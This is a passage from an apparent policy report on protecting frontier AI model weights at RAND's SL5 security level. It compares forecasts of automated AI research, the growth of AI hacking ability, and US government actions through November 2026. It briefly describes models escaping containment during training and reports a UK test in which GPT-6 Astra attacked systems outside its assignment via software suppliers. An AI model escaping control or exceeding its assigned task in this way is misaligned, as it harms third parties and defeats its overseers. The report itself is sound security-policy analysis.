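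The incident also took place during training and testing. An inference site would have helped only if OpenAI had moved the models there before they escaped, and it couldn't have been used for the training. Again, the company would have needed the more expensive kind of facility, or at least an isolated network for its most capable models during development.

Containment is useful even if SL5 would do little for the American lead. A rival might learn the same methods and release an equally capable model a few months later, but the company would still have kept its own model from attacking other people's systems. It could not control the rival's model, which anyone could run on an ordinary server if the weights were public.

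## How soon is the protection needed, and could a program be ready in time?

A two- to three-year program starting in January 2027 would end 10 to 22 months after March 2028, the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. But it would end about 20 years before the typical expert in one survey expects AI to outdo top professionals at every kind of desk work. The case for hurrying depends on which forecast is right and on which event makes SL5 necessary, and SL5's proponents disagree about the event.

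### When SL5 could be ready

The published timelines look more alike than they are, because they end at different points.

| Source | Published | Timeline | What would exist at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2024 | "Years" for some measures, with no firm date | Those measures in use |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Within three years, so by May 2028 | The option to deploy SL5 |
| Nevo, for IFP | August 2025 | Two to three years | Tools and perhaps pilot sites |
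| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The option, with activation within six months |
| RAND | August 2026 | "Today" | The technology for an inference site, which someone must still design and build |

Only RAND's 2024 report counts the time needed to put measures into use, which can add years. If the Task Force meets its target in December 2029 and a company decides the same day to activate SL5, the company could be working under SL5 by June 2030. If it first waits a year to see what its rivals do, the date becomes June 2031.

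The Task Force's target has moved. In May 2025 Thiergart spoke of having the option within three years, "ideally shorter," and said the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two. The draft standard, ten months later, gives a target of 2028 or 2029. The end of 2029 would be 19 months after her three-year deadline. Much of the change is probably because the draft deals mainly with buildings and chips, which can't be hurried much.

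RAND's "today" sounds like the earliest date, but it is the hardest to compare with the rest because it refers to the parts, not a finished design. A team that began in January 2027 and wanted to open the site by March 2028 would have 14 months to design it, build it and let experts attack it. That might be enough for a small proof of concept, but it seems very short for anything agencies would rely on every day.

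Secure training will take longest, because it needs new chips. If a company and a chip maker agreed on a design in January 2027 and needed only two years, the first suitable chips would arrive in January 2029, and the company would still have to test and install them. *AI Security Priorities* gives industry estimates that enclosures able to resist the strongest states will be available between January 2028 and July 2030.

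### Which event creates the need?

RAND wrote in 2024 that its security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required," and it did not tie them to any event. Later authors have had to choose a triggering event themselves, and their choices differ.

Nevo ties the need for protection to AI's strategic importance. In his essay for IFP, he writes that if national security depended tomorrow on keeping AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes what such importance could look like. It argues that China's military already uses American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones too, for example to find unknown software flaws and attack American infrastructure. Because this strategic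 value grows with each model, officials who waited for a clear moment to act might never see one.

The Task Force's main trigger for SL5 protection is the full automation of AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not exist by then. The company would decide which of its models have reached that point. This is convenient, but the company would also lose the most from slower research.

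Other authors, including METR, judge the need by dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. By that measure, protection may already be needed. The Institute for Progress reports that current models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Anthropic's Mythos is also much better at hacking than earlier models.

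A program that ends in 2029 would come too late to stop the abilities of 2026 models from spreading. The institute expects Chinese organizations to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of this year, so even perfect protection of the Mythos weights would have delayed their access to such abilities by only months. The relevant dangers for a program starting now are those of models that companies will train near the end of the decade.

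The date matters most for automated research, since a thief who takes a model that can do AI research may be able to build its successors. Thiergart adds an argument that doesn't depend on an American lead. She calls the moment when AI does most of the critical research the "snowball point." If two countries reach it at about the same time, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other, because the one that loses a few weeks may never catch up. She admits that nobody knows whether a delay of days, weeks or months would put a country permanently behind. If she is right, the protection has to be working by the snowball point, and it is more urgent if a rival has equally good models.

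Either way, the company needs the protection by the start of the training run. If the run takes six months and the company wants to finish it in March 2028, the site has to open by September 2027.

### What the forecasts measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. This is a target rather than a forecast, and an AI company has commercial reasons to announce an ambitious one. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

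Even if OpenAI builds an automated researcher on schedule, research might not be fully automated. The system could run most experiments but still need people to choose the direction, in which case the Task Force's trigger would come somewhat later than March 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder" that could do all the programming at a leading AI project. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives two median dates for this, mid-2028 and mid-2030. A median here is the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to fall before or after. The Institute for Progress explains that models of automated AI research usually require both programming and "research taste", or good judgment about which experiments are worth trying. The evidence of progress in taste is less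 clear. The arrival of an automated coder would therefore be a late warning that SL5 was about to be needed, though the need itself might come later.

The institute also cites an estimate from a simple METR model that AI will have automated more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The last 1 percent could matter a lot if it contains the decisions that must be made before all the other work can proceed.

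The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. As a rough estimate, half of that 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI before 2050.

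The 2050 date is late partly because the survey defines AGI as a system better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could automate AI research without meeting that standard in law, and a foreign state would still want to steal it. The 2050 date is therefore only a limited guide to when SL5 will be needed. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results imply the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

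A separate disagreement concerns what happens after automation. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models improving at a new, faster rate, while the independent group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of August 2026. Full automation might sharply accelerate progress, or it might only sustain the present pace as further gains become harder to find. An AI company could therefore reach its target on time and find that the world changes more slowly than it expected.

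### A program that starts in January 2027

Nevo's two to three years, starting in January 2027, would end in January 2029 or January 2030. The table compares both end dates with the forecasts. In the table, "mid" means 1 July, and a year without a month means 1 January.

| Event | Date | If the program ends in January 2029 | If it ends in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | 10 months late | 22 months late |
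| Automated coder (AI Futures, earlier median) | Mid-2028 | 6 months late | 18 months late |
| Automated coder (AI Futures, later median) | Mid-2030 | 18 months early | 6 months early |
| 99 percent of AI research tasks (METR's model) | 2032 | 3 years early | 2 years early |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | 2050 | 21 years early | 20 years early |

These figures are optimistic about the program's timing. If a company then needs six months to activate SL5, it will miss OpenAI's target by 16 to 28 months and lose the six-month margin before mid-2030. Full-scale sites might open even later.

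If the government had started a two-year sprint when IFP published Nevo's essay in August 2025, the sprint would have ended seven months before March 2028. A three-year sprint would have ended five months after. Starting in January 2027 would push those end dates back 17 months, to January 2029 and January 2030. For a three-year program plus six months of activation to be ready by March 2028, work would have had to begin in September 2024, only four months after RAND defined the levels. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the effort was "probably about three years late."

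The harm from a 10-month gap in protection would depend on how much automation speeds up AI research. If automated research only continues the current trend, a state that stole a model during the gap would gain a valuable system, but newer, better-protected American models would overtake it. The program would have missed one or two generations of models and could protect all the later ones. If automation causes the rapid acceleration that Thiergart describes, the first theft or act of sabotage could decide the race, and a site that opened 10 months later might have little left to protect. The disagreement about acceleration matters as much as the date of automation, and there is less evidence about it.

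Some protection could be ready by March 2028 whatever happens to the larger program. A company that began RAND's SL3 controls in January 2027 and took the full 12 months would finish by January 2028. In the same period, it could cap the amount of data leaving its sites and reduce the number of people who can access the weights. The government might also have a small inference site working by then. These measures would not provide SL5 protection for a company training its most important model, but they would make the 10 to 22 months less dangerous.

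### If the slow forecasts are right

If the trigger comes in 2050, a three-year program with six months of activation could start in mid-2046 and still be on time. A site that opened in January 2030 would not serve this purpose for 20 years. If it needed new equipment every five years, the working life RAND expects of its inference site, the government would have to refit it three times before the trigger.

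More time would also allow a better design. Thiergart's plans for SL5 rely on compensating controls, which make up for weaknesses that nobody has time to remove. She said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to work only with American citizens. A program designed for 2028 therefore has to accept suppliers and staff that a program designed for 2050 could replace. Over 20 years, the country could build trusted chip factories, train and vet a much larger workforce, and wait for better methods of inspecting finished chips.

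The slow forecast therefore weakens the case for full-scale sites now. It weakens the case for research much less, because work on verified software and resistant chips would be the basis for the later program and would improve ordinary computer security in the meantime. It also does not reduce any need that comes from military or intelligence use, since an agency running a sensitive model in 2029 would have to protect it whether or not the model could do AI research.

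A plan should not rely on 2050 alone, because a median leaves half of the probability on earlier dates. On the rough calculation above, the chance of AGI before 2050 is about 40 percent, including some chance in the next ten years. At the other extreme, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). On his estimate, even the two-year program would probably finish too late.

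### The attacker improves in the meantime

RAND defined SL5 by the attacker it has to stop, one who is years ahead of public expertise. As public expertise grows, that attacker will be more capable in 2030 than in 2024, so measures that met SL5 in 2024 may no longer meet it when the building opens.

AI models have recently become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May 2025 Thiergart said that somebody had reached a new milestone by using OpenAI's o3 to find one unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. About a year later, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reported that Mythos had flagged more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws for roughly 50 partner organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. It could also combine flaws and write working attacks by itself.

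The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. It also calculated progress on METR's software tasks, which METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 50-fold over a two-year program and about 380-fold over three years. With the seven-month doubling time that the Institute for Progress uses, it would grow about 11-fold over two years and 35-fold over three. Because these estimates range from 11-fold to 380-fold, it is very hard to predict what an attacker could do in January 2030. Software tasks also leave out much of what a spy has to do, such as getting into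 a guarded building.

A later test by the UK institute is closer to the threats that SL5 has to stop. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase may reflect greater willingness as well as greater skill, so it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed if a hacker told it to try. Still, the test shows that a model can carry out a whole attack of a kind that RAND associates with capable groups.

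AI will probably help weaker attackers most. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten experienced people, and its OC4 attacker has 100. If each of the ten could direct AI agents that did the work of nine more specialists, the group would have as much labor as an OC4 operation. It still wouldn't have a state's secret access to communications networks, legal cover or trained burglars. Digital defenses at SL3 may therefore become inadequate against criminals before the physical defenses a site needs against states change.

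Defenders can use the same models. R&D World reported that Cloudflare, a large internet company, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and that its team judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. RAND notes that attackers often find flaws years before anyone reports them, so capable states probably keep several in reserve. If an AI company finds and fixes one of these before the state uses it, the state loses an attack that may have taken years to prepare.

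A repair helps only once it is installed, and people are often slow to install it. The makers of the SamSam ransomware attacked victims between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. The theft from the password company LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw that could have been repaired more than two years earlier. An attacker with an AI model can use it to work out what each new repair fixes and look for machines that don't have it yet.

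This is especially a problem for RAND's inference site, whose software is supposed to stay fixed. If a new model finds a serious flaw in that software in 2031, the operators must either leave the flaw in place or open the site to fix it. AI might reduce the problem by helping to prove the software correct beforehand, which the Galois trial is meant to test. As attackers improve, isolation and small, verified components become more valuable compared with defenses that rely on finding every bug.

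AI could also shorten parts of the program, including code audits and translation, but it would help less with the slowest parts. If software takes 24 months and construction takes 30, and the two run in parallel, halving the software time would not bring the opening forward.

### Too early or too late

A government that starts too early wastes money and may build the wrong thing. RAND proposed a sealed device in 2024, then a whole building in 2026. It also warned in 2024 that its advice on AI-specific protections was likely to change rapidly. Money spent on the first design would not have been available for the second. Requiring companies to work under SL5 before they needed it would also slow their research.

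A government that starts too late can't make up the lost time or recall stolen weights. The Institute for Progress also worries that, after a disaster, public pressure might lead politicians to choose badly reasoned measures, such as a broad ban on new data centers. In security, the equivalent might be a sudden order to lock down every laboratory, which could halt useful research without stopping a spy who was already inside.

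A simple calculation helps compare the two mistakes. Suppose a three-year program could start in January 2027 and be ready in January 2030, or start two years later and be ready in January 2032. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that the need arises before 2030, a 20 percent chance that it arises in 2030 or 2031, and a 50 percent chance that it arises later. Both programs would be late if the need arose before 2030, though the earlier one would be less late, and both would be on time if it arose after 2031. Starting early changes whether the program is ready in time only if the need arises in 2030 or 2031, a 20 percent chance.

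If starting early wastes $500 million on work that engineers have to redo, it is still worthwhile if being unprotected in 2030 and 2031 would cost the country more than $2.5 billion. If it wastes $20 billion on buildings and chips that go out of date, the harm has to exceed $100 billion. These thresholds depend on invented probabilities, but the comparison holds for a wide range of them. Research, chip design and a pilot are easy to justify even for someone who doubts that AI will automate its own research soon. Full-scale sites are justified only for someone who thinks the danger is both fairly near and very large.

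The government could make the two decisions separately, starting the slow, inexpensive work in January 2027 and setting a date, perhaps a year later, to decide about the large sites. By January 2028, OpenAI's deadline would be two months away, and the government would have much better evidence of whether the company was going to meet it. Waiting for that evidence would delay construction by up to a year, so the agencies should use the time to choose land, arrange electric power and finish the designs.

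## What has the US government done so far?

By mid-November 2026, the US government had drafted a security analysis for AI data centers. It had also told agencies to write guidance, change contract rules, plan high-security computing sites and help AI companies keep out spies. There is no public record of an official SL5 standard or a funded federal program to reach SL5. That record is most reliable up to August 2026, when the Institute for Progress was still asking for a government prototype and guidelines at SL4 or SL5. Later or classified work may be missing.

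### A first draft for AI data centers

Much of the official work on standards goes back to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the announcement of its July workshop, the plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Institute for Progress asks that CAISI and the NSA write guidelines for preventing the theft of weights, and describes this request as consistent with the plan. An action plan can't provide funding, however, and the standards still had to be written.

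A year later, NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, numbered SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Guo and Tomlinson work at NIST's computer security division and CAISI. The draft starts from supercomputers, the machines scientists use for large simulations, because NIST has already analyzed the threats to them and developed an overlay of security controls. It is the equivalent threat analysis for AI data centers. It divides a data center into four zones and looks for differences from supercomputers that create new risks.

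| Zone | What happens there | Main difference from a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Users and administrators log in; a gateway receives requests for the AI models | Much more contact with outsiders |
| Computing | Chips train and run the models | Densely packed AI chips, which several customers may share |
| Data storage | The site keeps training data and models | Frequent exchange of data with outside systems |
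| Management | Administrators configure and monitor the machines | Much more monitoring and logging |

The draft covers several weaknesses that an SL5 program would have to fix. For example, if an operator doesn't clear a chip's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read the data left there. Guo and Tomlinson also warn about the baseboard management controllers that Harris and Harris want to replace. An attacker who takes one over can change how the server starts and may keep control even after the owner reinstalls everything.

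Their advice on these threats is general. They recommend continuously checking every user and device, using hardware that verifies software before running it, and having a person approve critical actions, such as deploying a new model. They note that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but don't suggest a rate. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard doesn't set a rate either, but it requires a physical limit.

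The two documents also differ on training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train a model together, and list the risks. The SL5 Standard would forbid a direct network connection between enclaves. An agency that wanted to combine the two approaches would have to decide whether a company could train its largest models across linked data centers.

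Guo and Tomlinson mention the strongest attackers, listing state-sponsored actors among the threats to a site's gateway and nation-states among those who might tamper with its hardware. But they don't sort attackers by ability, as RAND does, or explain which measures would stop which attacker. An operator could follow all their advice and still not know whether the site was at SL2 or SL4.

The draft also leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which are among the slowest parts of SL5 to prepare. NIST plans to cover them in related work. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems, such as classified networks, only if the officials responsible for those systems agree. NIST therefore probably couldn't set the rules alone for a pilot site that ran models for intelligence agencies.

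The draft may be more useful against distillation, which SL5 doesn't prevent in a model that serves the public. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to record requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns and screen prompts before they reach the model. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft makes security a shared duty of the data center operator, the model's owner and its users, but emphasizes the operator more. A company that rents its computing power would therefore need to specify in its contracts who watches for distillation and who must stop it.

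CAISI may be preparing something closer to a standard. At the July workshop, Tomlinson gave a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework," in the same session as Thiergart's talk on the SL5 overlay and one by RAND's Jair Aguirre on SL3. The title doesn't specify which attackers CAISI wants to stop. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave opening remarks, and the Defense Department's supercomputing program helped organize the event. NIST's agenda lists speakers from chip, cloud and security companies but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose weights a standard would have to protect.

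A speaker from the University of Bristol described applying the UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework to an AI supercomputer. This is evidence of some allied work on securing AI computing, but not of a British program for SL5.

### What Congress has required

Congress addressed theft by foreign states more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA's director to develop and publish guidance on defending AI against hostile states. The agency's AI Security Center, which Congress had written into law a year earlier, is responsible for this work, according to Lawfare.

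The director has to identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, and ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks on it. The guidance must also cover the parts of AI development that would help a foreign state most if it gained access to them, which could include algorithmic insights as well as weights. The NSA may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may provide computing resources for the work.

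This section is the closest Congress has come to enacting the guidelines that the Institute for Progress wants. But it contains no deadline, no money and no required level of protection, so the NSA could comply with a short list of good practices. The agency may also classify the guidance, which would allow more detail about foreign methods but prevent many of the engineers who need the guidance from reading it. Eight months after the law took effect, the institute was still calling for guidelines at SL4 or SL5.

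The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) could have more force because it leads to rules that companies must follow. The Defense Department must write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then add the resulting practices to its contract rules. The framework must cover a model's weights, source code, training data and methods. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest rules must give them protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems."

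A strict reading of that phrase could bring the top requirements close to SL5, since RAND's benchmark relies on the rules for Top Secret compartmented information. But national security systems also include less sensitive military networks, so the department could choose something much weaker. The department must also weigh slower AI development against better security. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a company down, so officials will have a lot of room for judgment.

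The rules would apply only to companies that have an agreement with the department, and only to technology connected with the AI the department acquires. This could leave out the model that most needs protection, because a company might keep its best research model for internal use and sell the department a different one. The research model would then be covered only if officials treated it as part of developing the model they bought.

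Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It only requires the department to update Congress on its progress within 180 days, which meant by mid-June 2026. The framework must include milestones, the resources it needs and ways to pay for them. Nevo's plan for a national sprint has no such schedule or itemized budget.

Another section covers security inside the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a required policy against counterfeit parts, poisoned data and unauthorized access, among other risks. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the policy within 180 days and a report on threats and countermeasures by August 31, 2026. These requirements may improve how the department runs its AI, but they don't produce anything companies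 could use.

### Two presidential orders in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the tasks he assigned mainly concern attacks on computers other than those storing model weights. He directed agencies to strengthen government networks and set up a clearinghouse where they and companies could coordinate repairs of software flaws. The order does not include a program to protect weights.

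It does create a process that could help officials decide when a model needs more protection. The NSA's director sets a classified threshold for hacking ability, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model." Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed during development. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

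Nevo left open when to activate SL5, and the NSA's assessment could serve as one trigger. For now, a company whose model passes the threshold doesn't have to protect its weights any better. The test also measures only hacking, so it could miss a model whose main strength is AI research. A company that waited until the 30-day access period to act on the result would have far less time than the three to six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for activation.

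Trump's second order came closer to the proposals. On June 5 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to speed up that use while protecting American models from foreign theft. In April the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the memorandum lists distillation among the threats that agencies should help companies resist.

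The memorandum gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with companies that wanted help. The permitted forms of help closely match what Nevo and METR had asked for:

- sharing intelligence about threats;
- running mock attacks together;
- helping to vet staff;
- improving the physical and digital security of data centers;
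- supporting security research that companies can't do alone.

The last item reflects part of the argument for a public-private program, that some of the research is beyond private companies. But the partnerships "may" include these things and don't have to, so an agency could follow the order by sending companies a monthly threat bulletin and supporting no research. Companies can also decline to take part, and four senior officials share responsibility, much as in Nevo's plan. The agencies have to coordinate their contacts with companies only "when practicable," so a company might receive conflicting advice from the NSA and the Energy Department.

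Trump also gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to plan how to provide national security agencies with enough computing power. The plan should include new AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements." Because these facilities would run next-generation AI systems at scale, they could be much larger than RAND's inference site.

This is the nearest thing to official planning for a secure AI site, but the memorandum doesn't define "high security," so the planners could choose a site that resists the strongest states or just another classified data center. They also have no instruction to let a company move its weights there in an emergency. Commissioning the facilities depends on money from Congress. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the plan or announce the partnerships, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials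 met either deadline.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the military or intelligence agencies depend on, or prevent its use. This requirement could make companies reluctant to put their weights in a government building, and it conflicts with the arrangement in which a company leaves an encrypted model at an SL5 site and keeps the key. The two sides would need to agree before an emergency on who controls the key. Otherwise, the company might refuse the transfer or delay it while lawyers negotiate.

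Officials also have to write baseline security practices for the AI that national security agencies use, and develop tests for "high-security AI systems." Those tests could help an SL5 pilot prove that it worked. The memorandum's classified annex, due in September, might contain more about foreign attackers than the public text does.

### Research money for other problems

The government has also begun a research program that resembles Kraprayoon's consortium. In 2026, NSF and DARPA, in collaboration with CAISI, announced AI Forge to fund university-led work on AI problems that matter for national security but have little immediate commercial value. Frontier AI companies and more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems. A nonprofit was to run the forum from the summer and connect the universities with the companies' models and computing power.

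AI Forge thus has nearly the membership that Kraprayoon suggested. However, its 15 research challenges fall into three other areas: understanding how AI systems make decisions, keeping them under human control, and making them withstand deliberate attacks. None of these areas is weight protection, although better control could help contain a model inside an SL5 site. Making a model resist misleading prompts does not make its weights harder to copy.

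The organizers plan to review the challenges every six months. Adding challenges on shielded AI chips or faster ways to inspect finished hardware would start the missing research quickly, because the government wouldn't have to set up another forum. Some of the work would still need a separate DARPA program, because universities can study the signals that a chip gives off but can't persuade a chip maker to redesign a product.

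### The fiscal 2027 bills

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested a far larger sum for fiscal 2027, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is more than 130 times RAND's highest estimate for an enterprise-scale inference site, and it falls within Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale facilities. If Congress approved the request, the Defense Department could pay for RAND's design with 1 percent of the money.

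That account does not connect the $46 billion with weight security, and Congress may not approve the money. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated." On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that defense funding and the fiscal 2027 NDAA were still unsettled, with Democrats about to take control of both houses.

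It also reported a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding and usually prevents agencies from starting new programs. In that case, an SL5 program probably couldn't begin in January 2027 unless agencies fit it into existing research programs, as Kraprayoon suggested for his own plan. Those programs might be able to include a design study or a small experiment, but probably not the construction of a building.

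The House has passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July to open debate, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that the House bill would renew a law protecting companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyberattacks. The law expires on December 11, 2026, and the House bill would extend it through 2035. If it lapses, an AI company might hesitate to warn its rivals or the government about an attack, just as agencies are supposed to be setting up the new partnerships.

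Members of Congress have made other proposals that deal with weights more directly. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls for an assessment of a centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence, led by the Defense Department. It also calls for strategies to protect model weights and the most important insights. The amendment would not start the project, but it would have the government examine the questions about security, staffing and the chain of command that Harris and Harris raised in their study of a similar one.

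A bill in the U.S. Congress counts the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. The House Armed Services Committee's list of proposed NDAA sections includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. Measures like these would not protect weights, but they would show the government where protection had failed and could give researchers better information about real attacks, which IAPS also wants.

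### The requests and the results

None of the proposals' main requests has been fully met. In the table, "partly met" includes action the government has ordered but may not have finished, and "not found" means no matching program appears in the public record.

| Request | Closest official action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines against weight theft at SL4 or SL5 (Institute for Progress) | Law requiring NSA guidance on theft by states; NIST's draft analysis | Partly met |
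| Security conditions in government contracts (suggested by IAPS for incident reporting; a possible route for the SL5 Standard) | Law requiring contract rules for the Defense Department's AI | Partly met |
| Threat intelligence and mock attacks (Nevo, METR) | Order to form partnerships that may include both | Partly met |
| Government help with vetting staff (Nevo; Thiergart and colleagues) | Same partnerships | Partly met |
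| Joint research forum (Kraprayoon) | AI Forge, which works on other problems | Partly met |
| Safer software through code translation and verification (Nevo) | DARPA's existing programs, without the separate one he wants for frontier AI | Partly met |
| DARPA managers for AI hardware security and supply chains (IAPS) | None | Not found |
| Secure inference prototype (Nevo, Institute for Progress) | Order to plan high-security facilities, with no prototype announced | Not found |
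| Full-scale SL5 sites (Nevo) | Request for $46 billion in AI infrastructure, with no stated link to SL5 | Not found |
| White House-led SL5 sprint with its own funding (Nevo) | Separate orders to several agencies | Not found |
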